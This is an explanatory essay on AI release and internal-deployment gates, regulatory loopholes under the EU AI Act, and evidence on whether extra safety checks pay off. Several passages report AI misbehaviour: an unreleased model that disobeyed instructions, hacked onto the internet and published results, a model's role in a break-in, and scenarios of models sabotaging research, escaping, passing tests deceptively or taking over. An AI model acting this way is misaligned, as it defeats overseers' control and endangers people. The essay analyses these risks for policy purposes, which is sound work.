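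Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, included this among nine criticisms of Anthropic that autumn. He also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on the use of models inside the company, and considered it weaker than the main policy. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei replied in October that both changes were necessary for flexibility.

Amodei also described the strategy behind them, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a company can build AI responsibly, so that others have to match it, and he wrote that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. On this view, if Anthropic fell behind because of a pause, it would lose the influence that makes its caution useful, while less careful companies carried on.

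The problem with this argument is that every developer can make it about every other. A promise to pause also matters most when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, which is when competitors are close. An exception for close competition therefore removes the promise in many of the cases it was meant for. People who think a single company's pause achieves nothing will see this as correcting a mistake, while those who think it could persuade other companies or governments to act will see it as giving up the main benefit.

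Both companies cite competition in their policies as a reason for the change. They also say that competition made the old rule wrong, so competitive pressure and a flawed rule are not alternative explanations here. Neither company blamed the cost of running tests.

Anthropic's later behaviour doesn't suggest that it dropped the pledge so that it could release a particular model. It began holding back its Mythos-class models in the same month, so a company can evidently wait without a pledge. But Anthropic chose how long to wait, and could have released the models sooner without breaking any promise to pause.

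### How could a company sidestep the EU's AI Act?

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how companies could arrange their business so that the EU's AI Act applies less to them. The paper calls this "avoision", an older legal term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

A practice counts as avoision under their definition if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against the law's purpose, and saves the company money or benefits it in some other way. They sort these practices by how much of the Act the company hopes to escape.

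| Aim | Possible method | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside the law altogether | Have a person pass on the system's advice, and argue that the product is no longer an AI system | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetically modified organisms didn't cover |
| Qualify for an exemption | Present commercial development as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
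| Fall into a less regulated category | Present a system for schools as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use | Chrysler designed a small car in 2001 so that American environmental rules would treat it as a light truck |

The first method works because the Act defines an AI system as one that runs on machines with some independence from people. If a program recommends rejecting a job applicant and an employee clicks "agree", the company could argue that the employee made the decision. But people tend to rely too much on such advice, so the applicant may be no better protected than if the program had decided alone.

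The research exemption covers systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, and results can move from a research team into a product. A similar exemption for open-source AI is meant to reward companies for sharing something useful. A company might claim it while withholding the documentation, or for a model that hardly anyone else can run because the hardware is so expensive.

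The third row covers how much work a company must do once the Act applies. For instance, a general-purpose model normally counts as a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ could stay just below that threshold by cutting the training by a tenth, and the model would probably be almost as capable. This wouldn't always work, because the EU can also classify a model by its abilities. But a developer could try to influence that judgement by choosing the benchmarks on which its model looks weakest.

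Responsibility can move between companies too. Most duties fall on the "provider", usually the firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A firm that buys the system and substantially modifies it becomes a provider itself. To avoid those duties, the buyer might change only the instructions it gives the model rather than retrain it, even if both would have the same effect.

Penalties explain why a company might prefer avoision to simply breaking the law. Suppose compliance costs €400,000 and the fine for breaking the law would be €10 million. Cheating saves money on average only if the chance of being caught is below 4 per cent. A lawful route around the rule, if the courts accept it, carries no such risk. (The €400,000, which Yew and colleagues cite as an incentive, is a worst-case estimate, so most firms have less to gain.)

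All of this shows only what is possible. Yew and colleagues say there was still little documented avoision of the Act, because it was new and companies were working out how to respond. They therefore rely on precedents from other fields, including some failed attempts. Google, for example, argued that an Illinois law on biometric data didn't apply to work done on remote servers, but a court refused to dismiss the case. Defendants in American patent cases have also tried and failed to pass off profitable work as experimental use. European courts may be just as unreceptive to such arguments.

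Avoision is also hard to distinguish from compliance. A company that trains a smaller model to stay under the threshold may have made a safer product, which is what the law was meant to achieve. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation. They suggest closing the harmful ones with more precise technical standards and with risk assessments by independent bodies instead of the companies themselves.

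A company that dislikes a law can also lobby to replace it, a tactic missing from Yew and colleagues' taxonomy. Calvin accused Anthropic of this in 2026, after it gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. He thought the bill had some good provisions but made it far too hard for the federal government to block a dangerous release. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. He also pointed out that the company had helped pass SB 53, a California AI safety law, and had argued for a stronger version than the state adopted.

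## Does holding back public release move the risk inside the company?

If a model fails a gate that covers only public release, the developer's employees can still use it at work, and perhaps have it help build its successor, without breaking any rule or needing a workaround. This is why some people who are very worried about AI think holding back releases could make things worse.

### What can go wrong before release?

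METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, is an early statement of the problem. An AI model can cause harm before release in at least three ways. Someone can steal its weights as soon as they exist. An employee can misuse it. And the model may pursue goals that its developers never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, even while it is still in training. A test just before release comes too late for all three, though it makes sense for a car or a toy, where the main danger is to the customer. METR still thought release tests were necessary, but wanted developers to pay more attention to the earlier stages.

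By the summer of 2026, AI models had been involved in security incidents before their public release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. An unreleased model also took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new airliner crashing on a test flight and landing on people who weren't passengers.

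The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a stronger version of the argument in mid-2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* is mainly about AI takeover, meaning that an AI seizes power for itself or for a small group of people. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. A developer finishes a model and holds it back from the public.
2. Employees use it anyway, and it speeds up the research that produces a stronger model.
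3. The first model helps to shape the second, so if the first has bad goals, or serves only a few people, the second may too.
4. After enough rounds, the company has a model that could take over if it were released. Only now does the release gate stand between that model and a catastrophe.
5. By then the gate probably won't hold. The model may be clever enough to look safe in tests or to win the political argument about its release, competitors will be pressing the company to hurry, and somebody may steal the model if it doesn't escape by itself.

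The public sees only older models, so voters and governments underestimate what AI can do. Outsiders also can't use the best models to study safety or keep up with the company's own power. Giving a few partners early access helps a little, but according to the post, it loses most of the benefits of public release.

There is good evidence for the second step. According to Transformer, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code by June, and OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. The third step is much more speculative. A model that writes code for supervisors isn't choosing its successor's goals, and nobody has shown that a current model has passed on bad goals this way. The argument therefore matters most for future models that do AI research with little supervision.

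The gap between internal and public models is already large enough to measure. *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 LessWrong post by Brinton, uses a METR chart to compare the best model available to most Anthropic employees with the best one available to the public. Between late February and late September, the average gap was about 5 points on the AECI capability index, or 5.4 points after allowing for the period when Fable was withdrawn. Points are hard to translate into months or danger. The four-month hold on Mythos is easier to interpret, since employees were using the model from 24 February.

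### What does a release delay achieve?

The simplest reason to delay public release is to prevent misuse, since people can't get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon from a model they don't have. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably make the next few months safer. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because defenders also need the models and society learns about the risks by using them. The post says delays would probably do harm over longer periods. The balance may also differ between cyberattacks and biological attacks. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against, but a model can refuse to help with them while hindering defenders less.

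Whether delaying release favours defenders depends on who else can get the same ability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes skilled attackers, such as state agencies, from opportunists. A state agency may steal the model or find a foreign substitute. Opportunists mostly have no other route, so holding the model back stops them. But if skilled attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction leaves the defenders further behind.

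One compromise is to give selected defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This works only if they finish putting protection in place before skilled attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need 1/*μ* years on average, attackers need 1/*λ* years on average, and the head start lasts *τ* years. If both times are random with a constant rate, the chance of success is:

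*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Commey uses a baseline in which skilled attackers take a little over a year (*λ* = 0.95). With a four-month head start, defenders who need three months on average would succeed about 65 per cent of the time, compared with only about a quarter of the time for defenders who need a year. The baseline is an assumption, and the paper is about models that anyone can download, which a developer can never take back. But the same calculation applies to a model like Mythos, and suggests that a hold helps much less if the defenders are slow.

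*Beware delaying public deployment* also concedes that releasing a model lets other companies use it for their own AI research or train their models on its answers, which speeds everyone up and shrinks the leader's advantage. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing early. A developer could partly prevent it by blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do.

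The other concession is that a release delay may be a step towards limits on internal use or on development itself, which could make it worthwhile even if its direct effect is bad. There are signs of this. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic, while holding back some releases, also limited internal use of one model until testing was further along. In July, two members of Congress, Trahan and Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, would require reports on the risks of internal use. But release delays may not have caused any of this. OpenAI also put new limits on its internal systems, and it says it did so because of the Hugging Face break-in.

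The post concludes that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use, though it is "far from confident" that release rules do more harm than good.

### Which rules would reach inside the company?

METR recommended in 2025 that developers at least test a model for dangerous capabilities before employees use it widely. It also wanted them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building one they couldn't handle safely. OpenAI now tests models during training and requires a safety review before internal deployment.

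Other proposals add a fixed wait, such as Anthropic's voluntary 14 days or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a legally required wait of 10 days that might eventually rise to 90. The wait would begin on the day the developer files a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint, calculated here from the exact weights of a checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

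| Rule | What it blocks | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety review | Employees' practical use of a model before the review | Training, testing and research use in sealed-off computers |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable | Alignment, security and safety work |
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models | Models that are not significantly more capable |
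| annawang's proposal | All internal use except safety testing | Further training of the model itself, models below a capability floor, and approved emergencies |

A developer could weaken the first rule by keeping a model in the research stage longer. Researchers in a sealed environment might still use the model to plan the next one, and the company could call this research rather than deployment. Sealing the environment does reduce other dangers. OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

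The 14-day rule depends on distinguishing safety research from capability research, which is often difficult. If a model finds a bug in the company's training code, fixing it may make the next model both more reliable and more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research is which. An evaluator inside the company could check a sample of the work, but thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators quite the employee-like access it promised.

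A legal wait avoids some of this if it applies to every developer and an outside agency enforces it. But a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them "significant". Suppose the law covers improvements of at least 5 points on some index, and the last model completed its wait with a score of 100. If the developer then builds models that score 104 and then 108, neither is 5 points better than the one before it. annawang's solution is to compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so the model that scores 108 is 8 points ahead and has to wait.

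Filing a hash of the weights makes it hard to swap models later, because changing even one weight would change the hash. The auditor can record the date without a copy of the weights, so a thief couldn't get them from the filing. But a hash can't show that anyone tested the model during those days, or that nobody secretly used it. A developer could also have a model do useful programming and call it a safety test, or deliberately give it a low score to keep it exempt from the rule. annawang proposes a penalty for developers who wrongly claim that a model isn't covered, but doesn't specify how large it should be.

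The rule deliberately lets the developer keep training during the wait. If it also blocked training of the next checkpoint, the developer would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. annawang also worries that methods would improve during a training pause, so progress would jump once training resumed. The drawback of the exemption is that a dangerous model can keep getting stronger during the wait and remains worth stealing.

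Brinton would instead allow developers to use only publicly released models for their own AI research. The release gate would then protect both the public and the laboratory, and outsiders could at least see which models were being used to build the next one. A developer could still technically comply by pricing a model so high that hardly anyone would buy it. The developer would also lose both money and research progress with every week of caution before release, which might tempt it to release too soon.

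### How much would the waits slow AI down?

Anthropic's 14-day wait may matter more than its better-known decision to postpone pretraining. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
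|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. Research continues during the postponement, whereas the wait applies again to each new model.

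These estimates are medians from very wide ranges of possible outcomes, and nobody can check a forecasting model of events that haven't happened. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significant improvements, so its effect would probably be smaller. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one, and the AI Futures Project has suggested that only models trained at least nine months earlier should help with AI research.

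A longer wait would also give testers more time. annawang points out that some problems are hard to find in a short test, such as those that appear when a model works on very long tasks, has a memory of past work, or runs in a large group of copies. Fourteen days may be too short to find them.

### Could a required wait make models worse?

Delaying public release may have an unwelcome side effect. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two companies racing to release an AI system. In the model, a system becomes better and safer the longer a company develops it, though each extra month helps less. Whichever company releases first gets more than half of the market, so each wants to release just before the other.

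In Qi's example formula, quality after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*γt*), where 1 is perfect. This illustration uses invented numbers: *γ* is 1, the companies discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, and the first to release gets 60 per cent of the market.

In Qi's model, a company with no competitor would release after 2.4 years, with a quality of 0.91. A company with a competitor can either release first or let the other company go first and then release a better model for the remaining 40 per cent. Going second is the better option until about 8.6 months, when the two are worth the same, and going first is better after that. Both companies therefore release at about 8.6 months, with a quality of only 0.51.

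If a regulator requires a three-month wait between declaring a model finished and releasing it, then in Qi's result the companies declare their models finished three months earlier and release them on the same date as before. Quality falls to 0.37. Qi's example measures harm as the square of the shortfall from perfect quality, so harm rises from 0.24 to 0.39.

If the regulator instead sets a minimum quality standard of 0.7, both companies have to keep developing for about 14 months, and neither can gain by declaring early. In this model, a well-chosen standard can therefore achieve the best outcome for society, while a wait always makes things worse.

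Qi's result depends on the assumption that development stops when the company declares the model finished, as in drug approval, where the manufacturer can't change a drug while the regulator reviews it. If work could continue, the company could use the three months to improve the model, and quality on release day would be 0.51 again.

That assumption only partly fits AI. A hash-based rule freezes one exact set of weights, and any change to them would start a new wait. But the company can keep training from those weights, improve the filters around the model, and file a new checkpoint every week. After the first wait, one checkpoint would clear each week, so the company would always be using a slightly old model but would have no reason to declare an unfinished one. The proposals by Amodei and annawang also restrict internal use rather than the release date.

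Even with a complete freeze, Qi's result doesn't seem to follow from the profits the model assumes. If both companies must wait three months, both earn their profits three months later, so the value of every option falls by the same percentage and the best choice stays the same. They would still declare after 8.6 months, with a quality of 0.51, and release three months later.

Companies would declare earlier only if something kept them from delaying release. A foreign competitor exempt from the wait could do this, because a company subject to the wait could keep up only by declaring sooner. Qi raises a similar problem with minimum standards, since companies may release first in countries without them. The model is better read as a warning about rules that bind only some competitors than as a case against waits in general.

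The standard also has problems. Qi treats quality as one number that a regulator can measure, and assumes that better models do less harm. In reality, a more capable model can be more dangerous, so the standard would have to apply to safety itself. Qi notes that the EU has struggled to write precise technical standards for its AI Act, and that a vague standard may have the same effect as a delay.

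### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

A waiting period sets how long a release is delayed but doesn't ensure that the model will be safe by the end. A regulator could instead limit the risk and let the delay last as long as necessary. Politicians are likely to want limits on both risk and delay, partly because they fear that China will take the lead.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when a government can keep both a promised ceiling on risk and a promised deadline for AI development. The ceiling caps the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan's example uses a ceiling close to the 1 per cent a month that the AI Futures Project has suggested for each company. The deadline limits how many months late any stage of AI development may run.

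In the example, the final model with no protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research would therefore have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is roughly 57. If the company uses all its computing for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months. (The rounded figures give 16.8.)

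Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12, for a total of 30 months. The 17.2 months of safety research would fit within that time. If the research were half as productive as assumed, it would take 34.4 months, and no plan could both complete it and meet the deadline. To fit, the research must be at least 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as assumed.

Even that is too optimistic, because it leaves no computing for building the model. Gan proposes that the company do safety research first and develop the model afterwards. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. The productivity this plan requires is at most 21 per cent above the theoretical minimum. At that productivity,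 the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent.

Nobody has measured the numbers that matter most here. The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the one-year deadline are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit that group's judgements too, so the 17.2 months is an illustration, not a forecast. Even if that figure is wrong, a government that has promised both limits will have to break one of them if safety research is slow enough, and it has to make the promises before it knows how productive the research will be.

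The example also suggests that delay alone isn't enough to reduce risk. Gan separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of having one in use. If a company takes twice as long to make the same improvements and does no extra safety research, the danger from building stays the same but the danger from use lasts longer, so the total risk rises.

Under Gan's plan, the company spends nothing on serving customers while it catches up on safety. Customers lose the entire value of the service for the first two years and 13 per cent of it over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the version of the plan with the smallest loss reduces that value by only 4.1 per cent over five years. Gan counts the lack of service only as a loss to customers. By the AI Futures Project's argument, it would also be dangerous, because for part of that time the company would be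 building stronger models that nobody outside could use.

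## Which extra checks are worth their cost, and which can be dropped?

Delay, false alarms, damage and workarounds are all reasons to leave a check out. Whether they are good enough reasons depends on how much harm the check would prevent.

### When does a check pay for itself?

An extra check is worth adding if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than everything it can be expected to cost:

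*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + *D* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

On the left, *p* is the chance of a serious fault that earlier checks missed, *s* is the share of such faults that the new check catches, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching one, minus the cost of the repair. On the right, *c* is the direct cost of the check, *D* is the cost of a day's delay, and *t* is the number of days the check adds. In the last term, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *F* is the cost of each false alarm.

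Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is considering a test that costs $250,000 and would delay a release by ten days, with each day of delay costing $200,000. The model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault, which would cause a loss of $1 billion, and the test catches half of such faults. It also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models, and each false alarm costs $20 million.

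The test is worth running because its expected benefit of $5 million (1% × 50% × $1 billion) exceeds its expected cost of roughly $3.2 million. That cost includes $0.25 million for the test, $2 million for the delay and about $1 million for false alarms.

If the chance of a fault is only 0.2 per cent, the benefit falls to $1 million while the cost stays almost the same, so the developer should skip the test. The test breaks even when the chance of a fault is about 0.65 per cent, or one faulty model in 154.

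The right-hand side of the formula should also include the cost of any harm done by the test itself, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking exercises, and the cost of workarounds. Suppose an older check prevents $20 million of expected losses per release, and the new test leads busy staff to skip the older check a tenth of the time. That adds $2 million to the new test's cost, for a total of about $5.2 million, and the test is no longer worth running even at a 1 per cent chance of a fault.

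*s* should also include only the faults that somebody acts on, because a test that finds a danger prevents nothing if the chief executive releases the model anyway.

For AI, *p* and *L* are the least certain numbers. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If *L* is $100 billion, the test in the example pays for itself whenever the chance of a fault is above about one in 15,000. There have been far too few releases to tell whether the true chance is above or below that, so a supporter or an opponent of almost any test could get the answer they want by choosing *p*. It is more useful to calculate the break-even chance and then ask whether there is good reason to think the true chance is higher.

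The answer also depends on whose losses count. A developer that expected to pay only a fifth of a $1 billion loss would value the benefit of a test at $1 million instead of $5 million, and would reject it even though its total benefit to everyone exceeded its cost.

### Does outside approval make software changes safer?

At many companies, a committee called a change advisory board must approve changes to important software before they go live. Companies make enough changes for researchers to study how often those changes go wrong.

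DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, reported in 2019 that approval by a board or a senior manager outside the team was associated with worse software delivery. It found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The surveys also supported the explanation that slow approval could make failures more likely, because teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier than small ones. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during the work, with automated tests to catch routine mistakes. Regulators often require that people not approve their own work, and review by a colleague still ensures this.

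These surveys can't prove that approval boards are useless. DORA says organisations often add approvals after their software has been failing. Suppose 20 per cent of a team's changes fail, so its managers set up a board, and the rate falls to 15 per cent. If teams without a board also have a failure rate of 15 per cent, a survey will show no difference, even though the board has prevented a quarter of the failures.

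*Implementing technology change*, by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed records of over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Of these, 1.6 per cent led to an incident, compared with 3.8 per cent of the nearly 68,000 that firms classed as major. Review boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The FCA questioned how much assurance such boards provide, and suggested that many do more to coordinate changes than to vet them.

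A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, though. About 96 per cent of major changes caused no incident, so a board that predicted every incident correctly would still have approved more than 90 per cent of them. The higher failure rate of major changes doesn't show that the extra scrutiny failed either, because those changes were also more complex. Judging the board's decisions requires knowing whether the rejected changes would have gone wrong more often than the approved ones, and nobody knows that because the rejected changes were never made. Even a board that rejects nothing might help if engineers prepare more carefully for its review.

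A firm could test how its board affects incident rates by letting a randomly chosen half of its changes skip the board. It would be sensible to exclude the most dangerous changes. The average firm in the FCA's sample made 35,000 changes in the year, enough to measure the difference in incident rates to within about 0.3 percentage points. An AI developer releases far too few models to test its release gate this way.

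The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year, and at firms that made smaller, more frequent releases. These findings don't support simply having fewer controls. They are also correlations, and a well-run firm might have both stable arrangements and good engineers.

### Does a second nurse catch the first nurse's mistakes?

A children's hospital in Sydney required a second nurse to check most medicines before the first nurse gave them. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and the error rate was 72 per 100 doses with one and 71 per 100 without. (The rates are so high because they include any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except giving a medicine at the wrong time.)

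Under the policy, the second nurse was supposed to verify everything independently, without hearing the first nurse's answer, but this happened for only 36 doses, or 1 per cent. For 92.5 per cent of doses, the first nurse gave the second some of the information, such as the name of the drug. A second nurse who expects a certain answer may well repeat the first nurse's mistake.

The Sydney observations therefore provide almost no evidence on whether independent double-checks work. They also don't rule out a modest benefit from the usual kind of double-check, because only 231 doses lacked a complete one. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher.

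The cost is clearer. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital, or A$2.7 million a year.

Double-checks did seem to help when nurses chose to do them. Nurses double-checked 416 of the other 1,577 doses, for which policy didn't require it. The error rate for these was 29 per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure. But nurses double-checked more often when they weren't doing something else, and a nurse with only one task may make fewer mistakes anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences like this, but the decision to double-check may also have depended on things they didn't record.

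Other evidence on double-checking is mixed. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, found that errors were less likely to be harmful if someone had double-checked the medicine. But the comparison included only errors, so it can't show how many errors double-checking prevented.

*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Units that double-checked the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. This is more likely to reflect differences in how sick the babies were or how thoroughly staff reported errors than any harm from limiting the checks. Units with no double-check at all had only 1.65 times the odds of units that double-checked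 every drug, a difference that could easily be chance, and it is hard to believe that checking the most dangerous drugs is worse than checking none.

Some obstacles to double-checking are practical. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the main ones, along with a belief that the check isn't needed. A hospital that required double-checks for fewer medicines might have enough nurses to do them independently.

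### What did random safety inspections cost employers?

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the workplaces picked with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

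In testimony with the same title, Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The benefit appeared to last at least five years, the longest period studied. The table below shows the effects on the firms' business.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
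| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence that inspections didn't destroy jobs is fairly strong, because they are unlikely to have reduced employment by more than half a per cent on average. The evidence on sales is much weaker, since the study could have missed an 8 per cent fall.

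The researchers measured injuries from insurance claims rather than from firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can make it look as if an inspection caused injuries. A new gate in AI could likewise appear to cause incidents if it made developers record ones they used to overlook.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later, much larger trial of federal inspections, which covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010 and found a smaller effect. Over about four years, workplaces picked for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). There was again no significant effect on business. The effect of an actual inspection is probably larger than 3 per cent, because about a fifth of the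 chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of those not chosen were inspected within three years.

In a later paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the same researchers (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated a larger effect, with each random federal inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. Arnold Ventures gives figures of 0.8 injuries prevented over the shorter period and about $3,400 in costs to the regulator per inspection. The regulator therefore spent roughly $1,400 to $4,300 to prevent each serious injury, which seems cheap, although employers also had to pay for any improvements.

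A factory keeps running during these inspections, so *D* × *t* is close to zero. This probably helps explain why they caused no visible disruption. The result is therefore only weak evidence about gates that make a whole project wait, but it is better evidence for scheduled checks like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### How did a hospital get rid of its routine tests?

Checks can persist after research has shown they are useless. Routine tests before cataract surgery brought no measurable benefit in a large trial published in 2000, and an American campaign called Choosing Wisely has advised against unnecessary tests since 2013. Yet 49 per cent of 69,070 cataract operations at US veterans' hospitals in the 2017 financial year followed at least one low-value test, according to *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* (Mudumbai, Pershing and colleagues, 2021).

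Doctors at these hospitals are salaried, so they had no financial reason to order more tests. Some of the 135 facilities tested nearly all their patients and others tested almost none, which suggests that local habits matter a lot.

A Los Angeles public hospital cut routine tests before cataract surgery by making a nurse responsible for reducing them. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Intervention to reduce low value preoperative care for patients undergoing cataract surgery*, she spent a fifth of her time on this for a year, reviewing medical records and showing senior doctors how often staff ordered the tests. The hospital also taught junior doctors and nurses to stop ordering them routinely, and one junior doctor helped write new rules. The table compares the results with those of a second public hospital that had no such programme.

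| Patients who had | Before | After | A year later | Comparison hospital, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preoperative visit | 93% | 24% | 67% | 89% and 91% |
| A chest X-ray | 90% | 24% | 12% | 75% and 83% |
| Laboratory tests | 92% | 37% | 28% | 98% and 97% |
| An electrocardiogram | 95% | 29% | 11% | 86% and 94% |

Most of the visits came back the following year, but the tests stayed rare. The nurse's year on the project had ended by then, which might explain why the visits returned, but not why the tests didn't. Perhaps a test has to be ordered by a doctor, who now knows it's unnecessary, while a clerk can book a visit out of habit. Whatever the reason, anyone who removes a check should look a year later to see whether it has come back.

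Serious complications remained rare at both hospitals. But the hospital with the programme was not chosen at random, and fewer than 1,500 patients took part there, too few to detect a small increase in complications. The earlier trial is better evidence that dropping the tests is safe.

Whether a hospital gains from dropping tests depends on how it is paid. The Los Angeles hospital received a fixed amount for its patients' care, so it kept any savings. It still lost about $42,000 in the first year because of the programme's cost, but expected to be $67,000 better off after three years. (2 Minute Medicine reports the first-year loss as a saving.) A hospital paid for each service would have lost about $88,000 over three years, although society would have saved $217,000.

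A company that sells AI evaluations one at a time would have a similar reason to keep a useless test, while a developer has the opposite incentive. It would be unwise to let either decide alone.

### How can a developer get more from its checks?

One way to decide which checks to keep is to match scrutiny to risk. Johnson and colleagues found that the federal regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing those with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. This is strong evidence for targeting, but the method relies on injury records from thousands of workplaces. AI developers have few records of serious harm, so they have to target by capability instead and run lighter tests on minor updates.

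Anthropic made a related change in October 2024. Its first policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods). The new version required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Anthropic said the policy as a whole reflected lessons from its first year and that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new policy a "more flexible and nuanced approach".

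There is a sensible case for the longer interval, because if the same staff run half as many assessments, they have twice as long for each one and more time to invent better tests. But a danger that appears at a random moment goes unnoticed for three months on average instead of six weeks. *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticised Anthropic for promising only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and argued that it should have committed to an assessment at least every six months.

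An interval fixed in months also allows more change between checks as progress speeds up. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates, six months allows about as much change as a year did then. The compute trigger partly fixes this, but it misses improvements that need little computing.

Another way to save money is to run cheap tests first. The digital bank Nubank does this with its customer service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the bank can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes. These simulations revealed failures in how the agents used their tools before any customer encountered those failures. The simulations don't test everything, because tools that could change a customer's account return made-up answers. Nubank therefore follows them with tests on live customers.

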